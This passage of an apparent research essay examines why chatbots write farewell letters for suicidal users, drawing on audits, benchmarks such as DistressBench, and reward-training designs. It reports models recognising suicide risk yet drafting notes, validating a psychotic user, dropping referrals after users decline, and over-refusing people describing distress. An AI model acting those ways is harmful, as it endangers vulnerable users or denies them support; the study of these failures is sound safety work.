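The psychologists also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's labels. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave resources in all six. The team concludes from this that Ash probably fails in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But what matters for a user at risk is the failure rate among conversations like those six, and six successes in six cases are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 46%.

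Stamatis and colleagues conclude that simulated tests are useful for controlled comparison but may misjudge how safe a product is in real use. Two of the four published tests they reran were no longer informative, because nearly every model passed nearly every time. Real users also expressed risk in ways that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. One user had devised a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, the classifier detected nothing, but Ash recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

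The audit can't show whether simulations make chatbots look safer or more dangerous than they are. The team ran the published tests on Ash's language model alone, whereas the real users had the complete product with its classifier and banners. The suicide tests also measured what the replies disclosed, while the audit measured whether crisis resources appeared.

The audit also doesn't count farewell letters. We don't know how many of the 20,000 conversations contain one, and outsiders can't check because the transcripts are private. The same procedure could count them if the judge and the psychologists also recorded whether the chatbot had done a task that helped the user prepare for suicide. This would need a large sample, because only six of the 600 random conversations contained any suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and requests for a farewell letter would be even rarer.

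## Whether models miss the risk or see it and help anyway

A model may write a farewell letter for a suicidal user for two main reasons. It may miss the danger, treating the letter as ordinary writing because it doesn't connect the request with the distress the user expressed earlier. Or it may recognise that the user may be suicidal, say so, and write the letter anyway. Counting the letters a model writes doesn't distinguish between these cases. Training it to notice fainter signs of distress would help in the first case but do little in the second.

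### What the replies can reveal

A model that misses the danger would probably write a farewell letter without expressing concern, and might offer to make it warmer or shorter. If it recognized the danger and helped anyway, it would probably include support or a crisis line with the letter. Transluce's finding that such help and support increasingly appear together therefore suggests that models recognize the danger but fail to act on it. But Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests.

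Both can be true, because a reply doesn't reliably show what the model detected. A model may register the danger without mentioning it, or give a crisis line without understanding the request. For example, it might judge that the user could be suicidal and repeat the crisis number, but still write the letter because it missed the most important point, the letter's connection to the user's death.

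When a safeguard classifier adds a crisis line as a banner, the banner also doesn't show whether the model itself recognised the risk. Similarly, the Raines say OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages for self-harm, but those flags don't establish what the model itself had recognised before it allegedly offered to draft a suicide note.

### Tests in which models seemed to miss the risk

Mpathic, a Seattle company, released a benchmark called mPACT in 2026. Fifty licensed clinicians designed its 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and Mpathic used them to test six major models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of Mpathic, said that almost all of them struggled with "more nuanced risk signals".

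This seems to suggest that models miss the risk, but Mpathic's other statements complicate that explanation. The clearest reports of missed clues come from its separate test on eating disorders, in which users could present their symptoms as dieting or fitness. Mpathic's announcement, carried by the American broadcaster WBOC, said that leading models often recognised distress even when the user didn't state the risk directly, but that their replies met clinical expectations less consistently. GeekWire reported the same pattern across all of Mpathic's benchmarks. So the company's results fit both explanations, and models are worst at detecting risk when the signs are faint.

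Mpathic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because leading AI companies pay it to improve how their models handle conversations like these. It benefits when a test shows that the models need more work, but it has reason not to embarrass its clients.

A November 2025 test of teenagers' accounts gives a clearer example of missed signs. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab sent thousands of messages to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* says that the chatbots did fairly well in brief exchanges about explicit suicidal thoughts but much worse in long conversations. In one long conversation, a simulated teenager with signs of a worsening psychotic disorder claimed to have built a device that predicted the future. Gemini answered enthusiastically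 and asked what kind of tool it was. Its reply expressed no concern, as one would expect if the model had missed the signs, although they were signs of psychosis, not suicide.

October Health published a log of its own tests of a chatbot called Luna, including one case that comes close to a farewell letter. The user wanted to record future messages for a niece. Luna treated this as an ordinary activity and didn't check whether the messages were a goodbye, so the judge model marked the case as a failure. This is a single case from a vendor's own log, and people also record such messages for happy reasons, but a question about their purpose would have inconvenienced the user very little.

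### Older tests that could not tell the difference

Some earlier studies measured only models' replies but reported that the models had failed to detect suicidal thoughts. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,308 texts that expressed suicidal thoughts indirectly. Two people had to agree that each text did so. The researchers sent the texts to eight models of the time and had GPT-4 score the replies. The share it judged appropriate ranged from 36% for Llama 3 70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5.

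Li and colleagues conclude that most of the models were poor at detecting implicit suicidal thoughts. But they never asked a model whether the writer might be suicidal. They failed any reply that offered only general reassurance, so a model that recognised the danger but answered badly could appear to have missed it.

The study's second run is more informative because its system prompt hinted at the risk. The prompt told the models that the person had been expressing concerns about purpose and belonging, and to respond carefully. Harmful replies became less common in seven of the eight models, falling from 20% to 11% for Llama 3 8B, for example. This suggests that some of the harm came from missing the context. But appropriate replies also became less common in six of the models, with DeepSeek-R1's share dropping from 61% to 34%, so the hint evidently didn't ensure a better reply. Because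 the hint was vague and didn't mention suicide, the result can't show how the models would have behaved if they had recognized the risk.

The Stanford test has a similar limitation. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote messages that a person with a particular psychiatric symptom might send. In one, the user mentioned a recent setback and then asked a factual question whose answer could endanger someone suicidal. They put some messages after excerpts from real therapy sessions and gave the models instructions based on clinical guidelines. The models responded appropriately to the messages about suicidal ideation only about 80% of the time. Across all the symptoms tested, 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time.

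For that question, the judge model checked only whether the reply gave the information, so it counted two quite different GPT-4o replies as the same failure. One expressed sympathy about the setback and then answered, with no hint that the question might be dangerous, which looks like a failure to detect the risk. The other, which came after part of a therapy transcript, urged the user to contact a mental health professional and then answered as well, which looks like a failure to act on the risk.

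Rosebud, which makes a journaling app, later put the question to 25 models. Semafor's *Gemini is most ‘empathetic’ AI model, test shows* reports that only three, two from Google and one from Anthropic, recognised the potential danger. The others answered, though a model can see the danger and still answer, as GPT-4o's reply with the referral shows. The result shows that the problem was still common in late 2025.

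### Recognition without complete help in DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest evidence that models often recognise a crisis and still respond inadequately. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published it in October 2026. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The user sends one message in 299 of these conversations and three in nearly all the others.

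Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten criteria. A language model drafted most of the checklists from a clinician's notes, and the clinician then rewrote them and weighted each criterion by importance. The criteria cover whether the reply identifies and reduces the distress, shows compassion, gives suitable resources, says the chatbot is not a clinician, and avoids moralising and harmful suggestions. Three judge models vote on each criterion, based only on the final reply.

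The median model met 82.5% of the weighted criteria for identifying distress, 70.3% of those for resources and 46.0% of those for reducing distress. Llama 4 Maverick, however, met only 20.2% of the identification criteria, so its failures more likely come from missing the risk than from seeing it and helping anyway.

Each model went through every conversation three times. In the best-known result, models met all the identification criteria in 36,337 of these runs but missed at least one criterion for resources in 12,824 of those, or 35.3%. The strongest model did so in 15.9% of the runs in which it recognised the crisis.

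News reports made this sound worse. TIME's article on the study, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), describes chatbots as good at spotting distress but often failing to refer users to resources. UA.News, relaying that article, said models recognised distress but offered no useful resources in about 35% of test dialogues. The 35% is a share of the runs with full recognition, not of all runs, and most of these did include some route to help.

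Rein and colleagues coded a random sample of 200 such conversations to find out what was missing. In 94.5%, the model encouraged the user at some point to contact a crisis line, an emergency service, a professional or a trusted person, and in 82% it did so in the final reply. It never did so in 5.5%, which implies that models gave no route to human help in about 2% of all the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis. Usually, the model made a generic suggestion where the clinician had asked for a specific service or safety step.

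According to Rein and colleagues, a team led by Kate Bentley found a similar weakness when it ran the VERA-MH test on ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care.

DistressBench doesn't fully define what counts as "recognition", so these numbers are less certain than they look. Three clinicians who scored a sample of replies agreed on only 75.1% of identification criteria, the lowest figure for any of the seven kinds of criteria. The guidelines didn't specify whether a reply had to say that the user was in danger or could show recognition by responding suitably. Some replies marked as missing the danger may therefore have acted on it without naming it. A stock phrase about distress could also be counted as recognition.

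### Why failing to refer is not the same as writing the letter

DistressBench shows that a model can recognise a crisis without giving a complete referral. A model that recognises the crisis and still writes a suicidal user's farewell letter makes a different error, because it gives help it should have withheld. Either error can occur without the other. A model might decline to write the letter but leave out the crisis line, or give an excellent referral and then write the letter.

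None of the seven kinds of criteria measures whether the model did a task the user asked for. The closest one covers harmful suggestions, and the median model scored 94.5% on it. A loving letter to the user's children might contain no harmful suggestion, so a response that recognized the risk but still provided the letter could pass. Forty of the conversations are about suicide planning and preparation, but high scores on them wouldn't show that a model refuses to help with preparation.

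Rein and colleagues also investigated why the models left out what the clinicians wanted, using a method that could be adapted to letters. They showed a model its own reply and a clinician's reply that met the criterion the model had missed, without saying which was which, and asked which was better. They then gave the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. In cases accounting for 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't prefer it. It failed to identify that reply in about 4%. When the missing item was a resource, the models defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their written justifications.

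Inability therefore probably doesn't explain most of the omissions. The models seem to apply a different standard from the clinicians, although part of the difference is stylistic. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with another model's that also met the criterion, models chose the alternative 34.0% of the time, up from 10.4%. A model's preference between two finished replies also can't show how it came to write the original one. Researchers could apply the method to farewell letters by showing a model its mixed response beside a version that keeps the support but leaves out the letter. If the model preferred the version with the letter even when told about the risk, better risk detection would be unlikely to help.

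DistressBench also shows that a safeguard can detect the wrong thing. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter, though Rein and colleagues couldn't determine whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. It blocked replies in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with an escalating user, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning and preparation, so almost all the planning conversations depended on the model to respond safely.

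### Which explanation fits better

Whether a model misses the risk or sees it and helps anyway probably depends on how openly the user has expressed it. If someone says they want to die and a recent model helps them with a farewell letter a few messages later, the model has usually recognised the danger and failed to act on it. Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT fit this pattern even though the model was older. It had urged her to seek professional support and still worked on her note.

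A model is more likely to miss the risk if the user has only hinted at suicide. DistressBench provides less evidence about these users, because in 77% of its conversations the user states the distress explicitly. It also can't show whether a model still takes a disclosure into account 50 messages later. Models scored lower on multi-turn conversations (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%), but Rein and colleagues caution that the multi-turn conversations may have been harder or had more demanding checklists.

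The rise in mixed responses doesn't show whether models miss the risk or see it and help anyway, because more frequent crisis referrals alone could cause it. None of these tests measured both the model's estimate of the risk and its response to a request for a letter in the same conversation, so how much weight to give each explanation remains a matter of judgement.

### An experiment that would separate them

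Researchers could measure both with a fairly simple experiment:

1. Write conversations in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts plainly, faintly or not at all, and vary how many messages separate this from a request for a letter to their family.
2. Stop each conversation just before the request and make two copies.
3. In one copy, ask the model to rate the user's risk of suicide. In the other, send the request for the letter.
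4. Repeat this many times, because a model's answers vary, and compare the ratings with the replies.

The separate copies are essential. If the researchers asked for a rating and then requested the letter in the same conversation, the question would draw the model's attention to the risk and probably change its reply. For a user who is in fact at risk, the results would mean the following:

| | Model writes the letter | Model declines |
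|---|---|---|
| Rates the risk high | Failure to act | Detects the risk and acts on it |
| Rates the risk low | Failure to detect | Declines for some other reason, such as the wording |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked for a farewell letter in 100 conversations where the risk of suicide is high. It rates the risk high in 80 of them and writes the letter in 45 of those. It rates the risk low in the other 20 and writes the letter in 15 of those. The model therefore recognised the risk in 45 of the 60 conversations where it wrote the letter. If it recognised the risk in all 100 but still wrote the letter at the same rate (45 out of 80), it would write about 56 letters. If it instead declined whenever it already rated the risk high, it would write only 15.

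Even a high rating would show only that the model can detect suicide risk when asked to look for it, not that it took the risk into account while writing. A third copy could test this by stating plainly that the user is at high risk before sending the request. If the letters then mostly disappeared, the model had been able to detect the risk but hadn't been using that ability. If they continued, it was failing to act on the risk. The plain statement would be a stronger version of the vague hint in the study by Li and colleagues.

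In a fourth copy, the researchers could send the request and then ask the model what the letter is probably for, instead of letting it write the letter. This would identify a model that rates the user's risk as high but thinks the letter is for a birthday.

Much of the material already exists. Another team could search Transluce's published transcripts for requests for a farewell note, cut each conversation just before the request, and ask the same model the rating question. ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets* gives access to the data from Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study. Those texts could help calibrate the rating question, but the team would have to add requests for letters to test whether a correct rating stops a model from writing one.

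## Why these tasks are harder to refuse than explicit requests

A model that detects a user's despair may still write a farewell letter unless it has learned to treat despair as a reason not to. Developers have trained models for years to withhold suicide methods, but they have published much less about how they train models to handle farewell letters, wills and stories about the user's own death. Several features of ordinary training also push models towards helping. The explanations below are compatible, but some have far better evidence than others.

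### Dangerous content and dangerous context

Information about suicide methods is dangerous whoever asks for it, because anyone could use it or pass it on. A developer can therefore train a model to withhold it from everyone and lose little. But whether a farewell letter is dangerous depends on who is asking for it, and the text of the letter may not show the danger.

A model that learns to refuse mainly from examples of dangerous content learns to connect refusal with certain subjects and phrasings, and a request for a letter to a sister may contain none of them. If this explains the failures, a model's refusals would depend more on how alarming a request sounds than on how much danger the user is in. It would refuse questions about methods even when it knows nothing about the user, but write letters even for users it has good reason to worry about.

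Some of the best-known tests also measure content. According to PsyPost, the clinicians in Ryan McBain's study rated each question by the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. A request for a farewell letter would presumably rate low on that scale, so a developer could do very well on such a test without training the model to handle such requests.

There is good evidence that refusals can depend on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. They attribute the difference to training that teaches a model to judge the user's intent from the prompt and then either comply or refuse.

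Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk and Refusal* that models can also refuse people they should respond to. They sent eight models 3,247 social media posts from three collections on suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, declined to engage with 21 to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B declined 9 to 19%, and most of the others almost never did.

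In the models whose internals they could inspect, the researchers then compared the numbers a model computes when it reads ordinary harmful instructions with those it computes for harmless ones. They used the difference as a signal of how close the model was to refusing. Although none of these examples were about suicide, the signal predicted which suicidal posts a model would refuse. When one refused post and one answered post were picked at random, the signal was higher for the refused post 88 to 93% of the time for Llama and 73 to 90% for Phi, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers suppressed the signal, refusals of these posts fell sharply.

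Refusals learned from other harmful requests do carry over to suicide, but models end up refusing people who are describing their distress, when they should engage with them. One possible reason is that a post about wanting to die shares vocabulary with a harmful request. A gentle request for a letter shares very little of that vocabulary, so models may not refuse it. This last inference is conjecture, because Goel and colleagues tested disclosures, not requests for letters. They also caution that their results don't prove that models mistake disclosures for harmful requests.

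In another part of the study, the researchers added labels to each post stating what it expressed, such as loneliness or a sense of being a burden. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the labels made no model significantly safer and made four of the eight worse. GPT-4o mini's share of replies with at least one problem, as scored by a judge model, rose from 39% to 57%. These results suggest that the models needed more than extra information about the context.

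A response protocol written with clinicians worked much better. Used without labels, it lowered the share of problematic replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Guidance on how to respond to the context seems to have helped the models more than a description of it. However, most of the models were small, and they were tested on single posts rather than conversations.

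Models can also refuse to write something because of the user's condition. In a test reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to draft his delusional letter. But a tender goodbye usually doesn't look odd, as a letter built on a delusion may.

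The two requests differ in whether the danger lies in the content or the context. That this difference causes the failures is a well-supported inference. A direct test would train a model to refuse only dangerous content and then measure how often it writes letters for users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts.

### Most people who ask for such a letter are safe

People write goodbye letters when they emigrate, retire or expect to die of an illness. They draw up wills on a lawyer's advice, and they write sad stories because they enjoy them. Among requests that show no sign of distress, the share that comes from people at risk is probably tiny.

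A low base rate makes even a good detector unreliable. Suppose a detector flags 90% of risky requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If *b* is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)).

The table shows this calculation for two invented base rates, a lower one for requests without any context and a higher one for requests from users who have already disclosed suicidal thoughts.

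| Out of 100,000 requests | 1 in 1,000 is risky | 1 in 5 is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests | 100 | 20,000 |
| Risky requests flagged | 90 | 18,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 4,995 | 4,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Share of unflagged requests that are risky | 0.01% | 2.6% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. If a chatbot refused every request the detector flagged, it would turn away about 55 harmless users for every risky request it caught among isolated requests. After a disclosure, it would turn away about one harmless user for every four or five risky requests it caught.

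The bottom row is perhaps the most surprising, because a request made after a disclosure is riskier (2.6%), even when the detector passes it as harmless, than an isolated request that the detector flags (1.8%). In this example, a disclosure multiplies the odds of risk by about 250, while a flag multiplies them by 18. What the user said earlier is therefore the most useful information for judging a request for a letter, and closer attention to the wording would not make up for losing it.

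Nobody has published the real base rates. The nearest figure is OpenAI's report that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that covers all users, and people who ask for farewell letters are not typical. The figure of 1 in 5 could also be too high, because people who have disclosed suicidal thoughts still need to write ordinary letters to landlords and relatives. But the conclusion would hold even if only 1 in 20 requests after a disclosure were risky, because nearly half of the detector's flags would still be right.

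The base rate more plausibly affects a language model through training, since the model doesn't perform this calculation when it receives a request. If almost every request for a letter in the training examples is harmless, and the approved reply is almost always a letter, the model learns to answer such requests with a letter. A model that had also learned how a disclosure changes the odds that a request is harmless would help with most requests that come without a disclosure and very few that follow one.

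In Transluce's simulations, Axios reported, models helped even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Base rates don't fully explain this. They explain why a chatbot will write a goodbye letter for a user it knows nothing about, and they are a good reason to allow it, but they don't justify giving the same help to someone who has said they want to die.

Hints fall in between. If a vague remark about being tired of everything raised the base rate to 1 in 50, about 27% of flags would be correct. Refusing on such weak evidence would wrong many people, which may partly explain why models do worse in what Axios called murkier cases.

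### The chatbot as writing assistant

Developers fine-tune chatbots to write what users ask for, such as emails, wedding toasts and stories, and they generally give fiction a lot of freedom because novels contain murder, war and suicide. A model trained this way may treat a farewell letter as another draft. If so, it would probably also respond as an editor would, by praising a strong line, suggesting a warmer ending and asking whether the writer is ready for the next step.

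Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), researchers at the University of Bergen, read chatbot transcripts closely, as critics read novels. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, they call chatbots' usual style affirmative narration, in which the chatbot accepts whatever the user brings and builds on it. Improvising actors follow a similar rule, "yes, and", but they also resist one another to create tension. Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots leave out the resistance and validate the user at every stage, a pattern the researchers call "yes, and yes".

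The researchers also argue that chatbots fall into familiar story patterns that give the user and the chatbot each a role. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, came to believe over three weeks in 2025 that he had made a great mathematical discovery. The researchers interpret ChatGPT as having cast him as a lone inventor and itself as his brilliant helper. Based on the Shamblin family's complaint, they suggest that ChatGPT acted as a productivity aide, with the user's death as the project.

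The same paper describes how quickly a chatbot can change roles. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about something else. When he asked it to switch back to search and help him buy a rake, its replies became businesslike again. In a conversation about despair, a request for a well-written letter might similarly move a chatbot from the role of worried listener to that of editor. Roine and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it would explain how a model can respond well to a disclosure and badly to the request that follows.

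When a user asks for a story about a character who resembles them and is preparing to die, the chatbot needs to ask whether the story is literally true. The fictional framing also makes that question easier to overlook. Roine and colleagues rely on the narrative theorist Richard Walsh, who holds that when people take something as fiction, the question of its literal truth doesn't arise. That is a sensible way to read a novel, but not a request like this one.

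Transluce's evaluation still found failures on task-like requests, which fits this explanation. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes the models as treating a clearly personal request as just another writing task.

The Bergen paper interprets excerpts that, as Roine and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers picked to support their case, so it can't measure how often chatbots behave this way. Their claim that chatbots validate the user at every stage is also too strong. OpenAI counts more than 100 times when ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help, and Google's Gemini told Brooks that his discovery was an illusion.

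The claim that the style comes from a drive to maximise engagement has even less support. It was made without access to the training process, and OpenAI says that holding people's attention isn't its goal. A company's account of its own aims is weak evidence, but the same behaviour could arise without that motive if developers reward a model for completing writing tasks and raters prefer agreeable replies.

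Researchers could test the writing-assistant explanation by taking one conversation with a clear disclosure and varying whether the final request is for a letter, a story, a list of bank accounts or a plan for the care of a dog. If the model's role as a writer is responsible, the model should help more readily with the letter and the story than with the list and the plan. If it helps equally with all four, the problem is a more general tendency to do what users ask.

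### What safe-completion training rewards

Training that rewards both support and usefulness could in principle produce a reply that contains both a crisis line and a farewell letter. OpenAI's safe-completion method is a good test case because the company has published how it calculates the reward.

Yuan and colleagues wanted to replace the choice between full compliance and flat refusal. They first train a model on examples with three kinds of reply. It can answer fully when the request is harmless, give general guidance when the subject is restricted, or politely decline and offer alternatives when it can't safely help. In the reinforcement learning that follows, two reward models score each reply. One gives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well the reply follows OpenAI's policy, and the other gives a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1. The final reward is

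*r* = *h* × *s*.

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, which makes its overall score 0 however helpful it is. A perfectly safe reply that helps nobody also scores close to 0 overall. A reply can score well on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wellbeing in other ways.

The effect on a farewell letter depends on how the policy treats letters. The next table gives invented scores for four replies to a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. In the borderline column, the letter alone scores 0.6 for safety, and adding a crisis line raises the score to 0.8.

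| Reply | Helpfulness | Reward if the policy ignores letters | Reward if letters are borderline | Reward if letters are a severe violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Letter and crisis line | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| No letter, but support and other help | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model learns to write letters if the policy ignores them. If the policy treats a letter after a disclosure as a severe violation, the highest-scoring reply offers support without the letter. Only the middle column would produce mixed responses, because a letter alone scores lower there than support without a letter, but the grader's credit for the crisis line gives the mixed response the highest score.

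The formula therefore doesn't by itself give mixed responses the highest score. They score highest only if the policy doesn't cover the letter, or if it treats the letter leniently and the grader lets a referral offset part of the violation. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether OpenAI's graders do this for self-harm. Their main tests used about 9,000 prompts on crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, so their results can't show how the method handles a suicidal user.

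Yuan and colleagues' method makes farewell letters harder to refuse because it shifts the focus from the user's intent to the safety of the output, and the text of a letter may look entirely safe. The graders score the user's prompt together with the reply, so they could take a disclosure into account, but only if the training prompt includes it.

Under OpenAI's revised policy on criminal wrongdoing, the model should still decline when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. An equivalent rule for suicide would cover a farewell letter requested after a user has disclosed suicidal intent. OpenAI moved towards this in May 2026, when it linked safe completions to its work on earlier signs of distress.

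The published results are good for the kinds of prompts the method was designed to handle. Human reviewers judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies to prompts about illicit behaviour safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3's in 32%. GPT-5's unsafe replies were also usually less harmful. A grader might treat a farewell letter with a crisis line above it as one of these less harmful failures and penalise it only lightly.

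GPT-4o was already producing mixed responses before OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5, so safe completions can't be their original cause. Other companies' models also produce mixed responses. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported preferring replies that were both within policy and more helpful when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the same two pressures exist outside OpenAI. The role of reward training is plausible but unproven, because more frequent referrals alone could also explain the rise in mixed responses. A developer could check it by comparing the scores its graders give to the four replies in the table.

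### Caution that fades in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that safety training can weaken in long conversations, but didn't explain why. Perhaps most safety examples in training are short, so a long conversation is unlike any of them. The user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts also becomes a smaller part of the text the model works from. Since a model predicts each word from the text before it, a hundred pages of agreement make further agreement more likely. Roine and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which the chatbot mirrors and magnifies patterns in what the user writes.

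Under all three mechanisms, a chatbot given the same disclosure and the same request should write the letter more often when more messages separate the two. No published test has measured exactly this, but OpenAI has reported on long conversations more generally. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that a later update raised the share of suicide-related responses that met its standards from 77% to 91%, and that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

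That second figure is less reassuring given the 50% improvement that OpenAI reported in May 2026 for long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, but if the share of safe responses grew by half, it can't have started above 67%, because it can't end above 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it started at 50% or lower. Either way, ChatGPT had previously failed in at least a third of these conversations.

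The two claims can both be true because OpenAI chose difficult cases for the later test. The comparison shows that a model can be reliable in long conversations as OpenAI first measured them and still fail often when an earlier remark changes the meaning of a later request, such as a request for a farewell letter. When the signs of risk were in a separate, earlier conversation, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39%, so by the same arithmetic its starting score can't have been above 72%.

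Long conversations don't make every model less cautious. In the psychosis study in which GPT-5.2 refused the delusional letter, 404 Media reported, the models that scored higher on safety, the newest GPT model and Claude, became more cautious as the conversations went on. But that study tested delusions, whose signs accumulate with every message. A user who mentions suicide once and then talks about work for an hour gives the model fewer signs of risk.

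Some of what looks like fading may be deference to the user. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined referrals up to ten times, then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of their first replies. After the user declined once, eight of the 17 stopped recommending it in at least half of their conversations.

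That drop came on the second exchange, when there was still little text, so conversation length can't explain it. The chatbots had apparently done what the user wanted. Nepal and colleagues also found large differences between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. However, the Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during that phase, so a chatbot that stops giving referrals may still be responding to the risk.

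The history questions come closer to what happens when someone asks for a letter after talking about other things. In 54% of conversations, the chatbot brought up outside help again after the change of subject. The odds of this were about ten times as high if the user had originally expressed an intention to act as they were if the user had only expressed a passive wish to be dead. For example, if the chatbot repeated the referral after 30% of passive disclosures, odds ten times as high would mean it did so after about 81% of disclosures of intent.

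The severity of the disclosure made a difference, so the models must have retained some information about it across the intervening exchanges. This is mildly encouraging, but a model might retain the disclosure and still write the letter. The study measured referrals, not whether a chatbot would do a task.

It also covered only short conversations, which averaged about 16 replies from the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg's conversation with ChatGPT, which her mother shared with NPR, runs to nearly 1,800 pages. The later results suggest that developers can reduce the weakness, but no public test shows how a current model would respond to a request for help with a farewell letter after a conversation that long.

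### The penalty for refusing too often

Developers also train models not to refuse harmless requests, for both commercial and ethical reasons. A chatbot that won't help with a will or a eulogy is a poor product, and one that refused every letter mentioning death would harm bereaved and dying people who need these texts and have given no cause for concern.

Developers' evaluations put pressure on models to avoid excessive caution. On the four-point helpfulness scale that Yuan and colleagues used, a hard refusal earns the lowest score, even when it is completely safe. A reply with only safety information or general wellbeing advice earns a 2. OpenAI said its May 2026 update aimed to connect signs of danger "without overreacting in ordinary conversations", and it checked that users had no meaningful preference for replies written without the safety notes.

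These checks are sensible, but unnecessary refusals are easier to notice than harmful help. A woman whose chatbot refuses to help with her retirement speech will notice and may complain. A suicidal user who receives the letter they asked for has no reason to complain and may even rate the reply highly. A company that relied on user feedback would hear far more about unnecessary refusals than about farewell letters its chatbot should not have written. People outside the companies don't know how much this influences any particular model.

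The same pressure might explain why, in all five pairs of consecutive versions that Nepal and colleagues tested, the newer version gave up on referrals sooner. For the two OpenAI pairs, the average number of refusals a chatbot persisted through fell by about half. Developers may have been trying to stop chatbots from nagging, but Nepal and colleagues say they can't determine the cause from their data. A chatbot that repeats a phone number less often also isn't necessarily more willing to write a farewell letter.

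Several results suggest that making a model safer for suicidal users need not make it less useful to everyone else, as it should if over-refusal were the main obstacle. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was both safer on ambiguous prompts and more helpful. In Goel and colleagues' study, the clinicians' protocol reduced both refusals and problematic replies.

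When Goel and colleagues suppressed the models' tendency to refuse without adding anything in its place, the models engaged with more of the suicidal posts, but the share of problematic replies rose in five of six comparisons. In Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the Reddit posts, that share rose from 48% to 72%, and the model mentioned the risk of suicide less often than before. A developer that penalises over-refusal without also training a good alternative might get a similar result, with fewer refusals but more problematic replies.

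## What a chatbot should do when asked for such help

A developer that stops its chatbot from writing farewell letters still has to decide how it should reply. Suppose an adult tells a chatbot that they want to die and, half an hour later, asks it for a goodbye letter to their family. The chatbot could write the letter and add a crisis line, or decline and give only the crisis line. It could also decline but keep talking and ask whether the user is safe, or offer to write something else, such as a message asking a relative for help.

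### Writing the letter and adding a crisis line

The best case for this reply is that it keeps the trust of an adult who has asked for a lawful piece of writing they could produce alone. Trust matters because some people talk to a chatbot to avoid a strong reaction. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an essay by the social worker Stacey Freedenthal, quotes a reader who lost her partner to suicide and says ChatGPT saved her life. It mattered to her that she could say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

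The main objection to writing a farewell letter for a user is that the chatbot can offer sympathy and a crisis number without it, and finishing the letter quickly may remove a reason to wait. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who studies suicide prevention and has had suicidal thoughts herself. She describes a crisis as tunnel vision in which suicide looks like the only relief, and says people are unlikely to feel the urge as strongly a few days or even a few hours later. If she is right, even a short delay could give the urge time to weaken.

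### Declining and giving a crisis line
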